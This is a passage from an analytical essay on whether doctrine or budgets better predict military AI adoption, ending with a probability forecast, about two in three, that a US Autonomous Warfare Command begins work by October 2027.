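One view is that doctrine and officers' writings mostly don't predict deployment. Armies write about far more than they fund, and once a project has money, the strategy paper and the budget line usually come from the same decision, so counting both as evidence counts that decision twice. On precision strike, a forecaster who looked only at Soviet factories would have done better than one who read Ogarkov. On this view, the test is whether forces use a project that appears in doctrine more often than an equally funded one that doesn't. If they don't, the doctrine adds no predictive information beyond the budget.

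The opposite view is that texts come first and show what the money is for. AirLand Battle described deep precision strikes nine years before American forces carried them out. A budget line for drones doesn't show whether pilots will steer them or they will choose their own targets, which is the difference that matters most for human control. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" terms appeared in no budget, yet it predicted the break with Anthropic.

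The war in Ukraine gives little support to either view. Russia fielded the V2U after its government had cut its AI budget by more than half, but the official texts did not predict the cheap homing drones either.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. A procurement notice is a better guide than a strategy paper to what a force will use AI for, and the paper adds little for someone who has the notice. Texts in which a force accepts or refuses a limit remain the best early evidence about human control, because purchases rarely reveal who must approve an attack. Both texts and purchases are poor guides to timing. Congress backed the 2001 targets for unmanned vehicles with a law and extra money, and the services still missed them.

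### Finance and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a force adopts a new way of fighting depends on the financial cost and on how much the force must change its people, training and habits. The financial cost covers the price of each unit and is lower where the technology also has commercial buyers. Horowitz judges a force's ability to make the organisational changes from its age, its spending on experiments and how narrowly it defines its main task.

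Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major organizational change, so few navies mastered them, and many others relied on allies instead. Suicide bombing costs very little, but it requires an armed group to change how it recruits and trains. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while many younger groups did, a difference that financial cost would not have predicted.

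The theory fits the AI cases fairly well. Onboard guidance for small drones is cheap, and soldiers learn it in a day or less, so it should spread fast, and it did. Putting AI into the routine work of every major American command requires each headquarters to change how it works, and Maven took about nine years to get there. But it is easy to fit a theory to known results. Horowitz deserves more credit for a 2018 article, written before most of these deployments, in which he expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to civilian technology, though he gave no dates.

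Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann also analysed adoption statistically, using data on which countries pursued armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Autocracies became more likely than democracies to do so after about 2011, when China entered the export market. What sellers offer might therefore predict acquisition better than the buyer's doctrine does, though the study is about who acquires drones and doesn't test doctrine as a predictor. Nobody seems to have compared forecasts from budgets alone with forecasts from budgets and texts together, which would test directly whether the texts help.

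If Horowitz is right, texts are most useful where they reveal how hard it is for armed forces to reorganise. *PLA Daily*'s complaints about officers who wait for permission show an obstacle that no purchase record could. American legislators have reached a similar conclusion about Replicator. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), a Senate staff member says that at the time "they were buying assets", and that the real difficulty was turning the drones into trained units that commanders could use. Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that the staff had Ukraine's drone service in mind as a model.

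### A live forecast: the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a command meant to solve that problem. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment and develop its own people somewhat as the Army or Navy does. The target date was 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and in a memo of 30 November its leaders promised "initial operational capability" by the same date. The Pentagon itself decides when a headquarters has reached that stage, which makes the goal easier to meet.

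The forecast could be scored as correct if, by 1 October 2027, the Pentagon has publicly declared that the Autonomous Warfare Command has begun work under its own commander or an acting one. The command could start under an existing command, as others have. A stricter test would require a full combatant command that reports directly to the defense secretary. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a smaller body with the same name, which has existed since April and should not count under either test.

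The obvious comparison for a base rate is other American commands since the end of the Cold War, excluding those that only changed their names.

| Command | Announced | Began work | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command | September 1991 | June 1992 | 8 |
| Northern Command | April 2002 | October 2002 | 6 |
| Africa Command | February 2007 | October 2007, under European Command; independent a year later | 8 |
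| Cyber Command | June 2009 | May 2010, under Strategic Command | 11 |
| Cyber Command, raised to a full command | August 2017 | May 2018 | 9 |
| Space Command | December 2018 | August 2019 | 8 |

All six began within a year. Six successes out of six don't justify a forecast of 100%, and a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 7 out of 8, or 88%. A more recent promise was not kept. In April Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare". Such a command carries out one part of a larger parent command's mission, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Five months later Hegseth announced a full command instead, with a date another year away. Counting that promise as a failure gives 7 out of 9, or 78%.

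**Legislation.** The general law on combatant commands allows the president to create one, as happened with Northern Command and Africa Command, although Vincent reports that a new command requires authorization from Congress. That authorization is certainly needed for the service-like powers, which Special Operations Command also got by statute. If Congress does nothing, a weaker command is therefore more likely than none. The memo plans for this case, stating that without new legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

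The annual defence bill is the most likely way for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command to be created. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version permits the command, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the draft as ordering the Pentagon to create it. The House committee's bill had no such language, according to Federal Budget IQ, so negotiators from the two chambers have to decide. The defence bill itself is almost certain to pass. Last year's became law on 18 December, the 65th in a row (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). This year's is more partisan, and the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November, Republicans had only weeks left before a Democratic majority takes over (Brest,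 2026, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*).

Some critics also think the idea is wrong. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that many robots will become part of each soldier's personal equipment, so central control suits them poorly. A Democratic Congress might find that argument convenient. The provision seems to have about a 60% chance of becoming law in time.

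The start-up money for the Pentagon's new autonomous command is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt (Myers (2026), *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Senate appropriators were already discouraging hopes of such a bill in June (Novelly (2026), *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). This threatens the drones more than the headquarters, because offices and staff cost a tiny fraction of $54 billion and the Pentagon could probably pay for them from existing budgets. The command might open on time but with very few drones.

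**Milestones and earlier deadlines.** Project Agincourt was due to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, must consult Congress by 31 December, and must put forward a commander by 7 January. Outsiders may never learn whether it met the first two deadlines. The third will become visible when the president sends a name to the Senate. That step matters because Cyber Command missed its original date of October 2009 by seven months while its first commander waited for confirmation. The Pentagon has a dismal record on numerical targets for drones and vehicles, but those targets required factories and working software. Project Agincourt mostly needs signatures, so the earlier failures are only weak evidence that it will miss its deadlines.

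The chance of success is about 80% if Congress passes the provision, close to the base rate, and about 50% if it doesn't. With a 60% chance that the provision passes, the forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, or roughly two in three. For the stricter version, a full combatant command by the same date, 65% with the provision and 25% without it look more reasonable, which gives 49%. These inputs are judgments, and another forecaster's result could easily be ten points higher or lower.

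Several events would move the two-in-three figure:

- The final defence bill includes the command: up to about 80%. If the bill becomes law without it, down to about 50%.
- The president sends the Senate a nominee by the end of January: up to the low 70s. If not, down to the mid-50s.
- Congress puts money for the headquarters into an annual bill: up by a few points.
- Hegseth leaves office: down by perhaps ten points, because the project's leaders report directly to him.

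The texts did contribute to this forecast. A reader of the budget request alone would have expected many drones, but not a new command or a date. Without the memo's sentence about delegated authorities, 35% would have been a fairer estimate for the case in which Congress does nothing, and the overall forecast would have been 62% instead of 68%. That is a considerable effect for one sentence in a one-page memo, which became public only because someone gave it to a reporter.

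Even if this forecast proves correct, it covers only a headquarters, not whether American forces will have used autonomous weapons by October 2027 or under what supervision. The Senate's plan would make the new command responsible for developing doctrine, so its first manual will probably appear in 2028 or later. By then, if the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, the forces will have ordered more than 200,000 drones.
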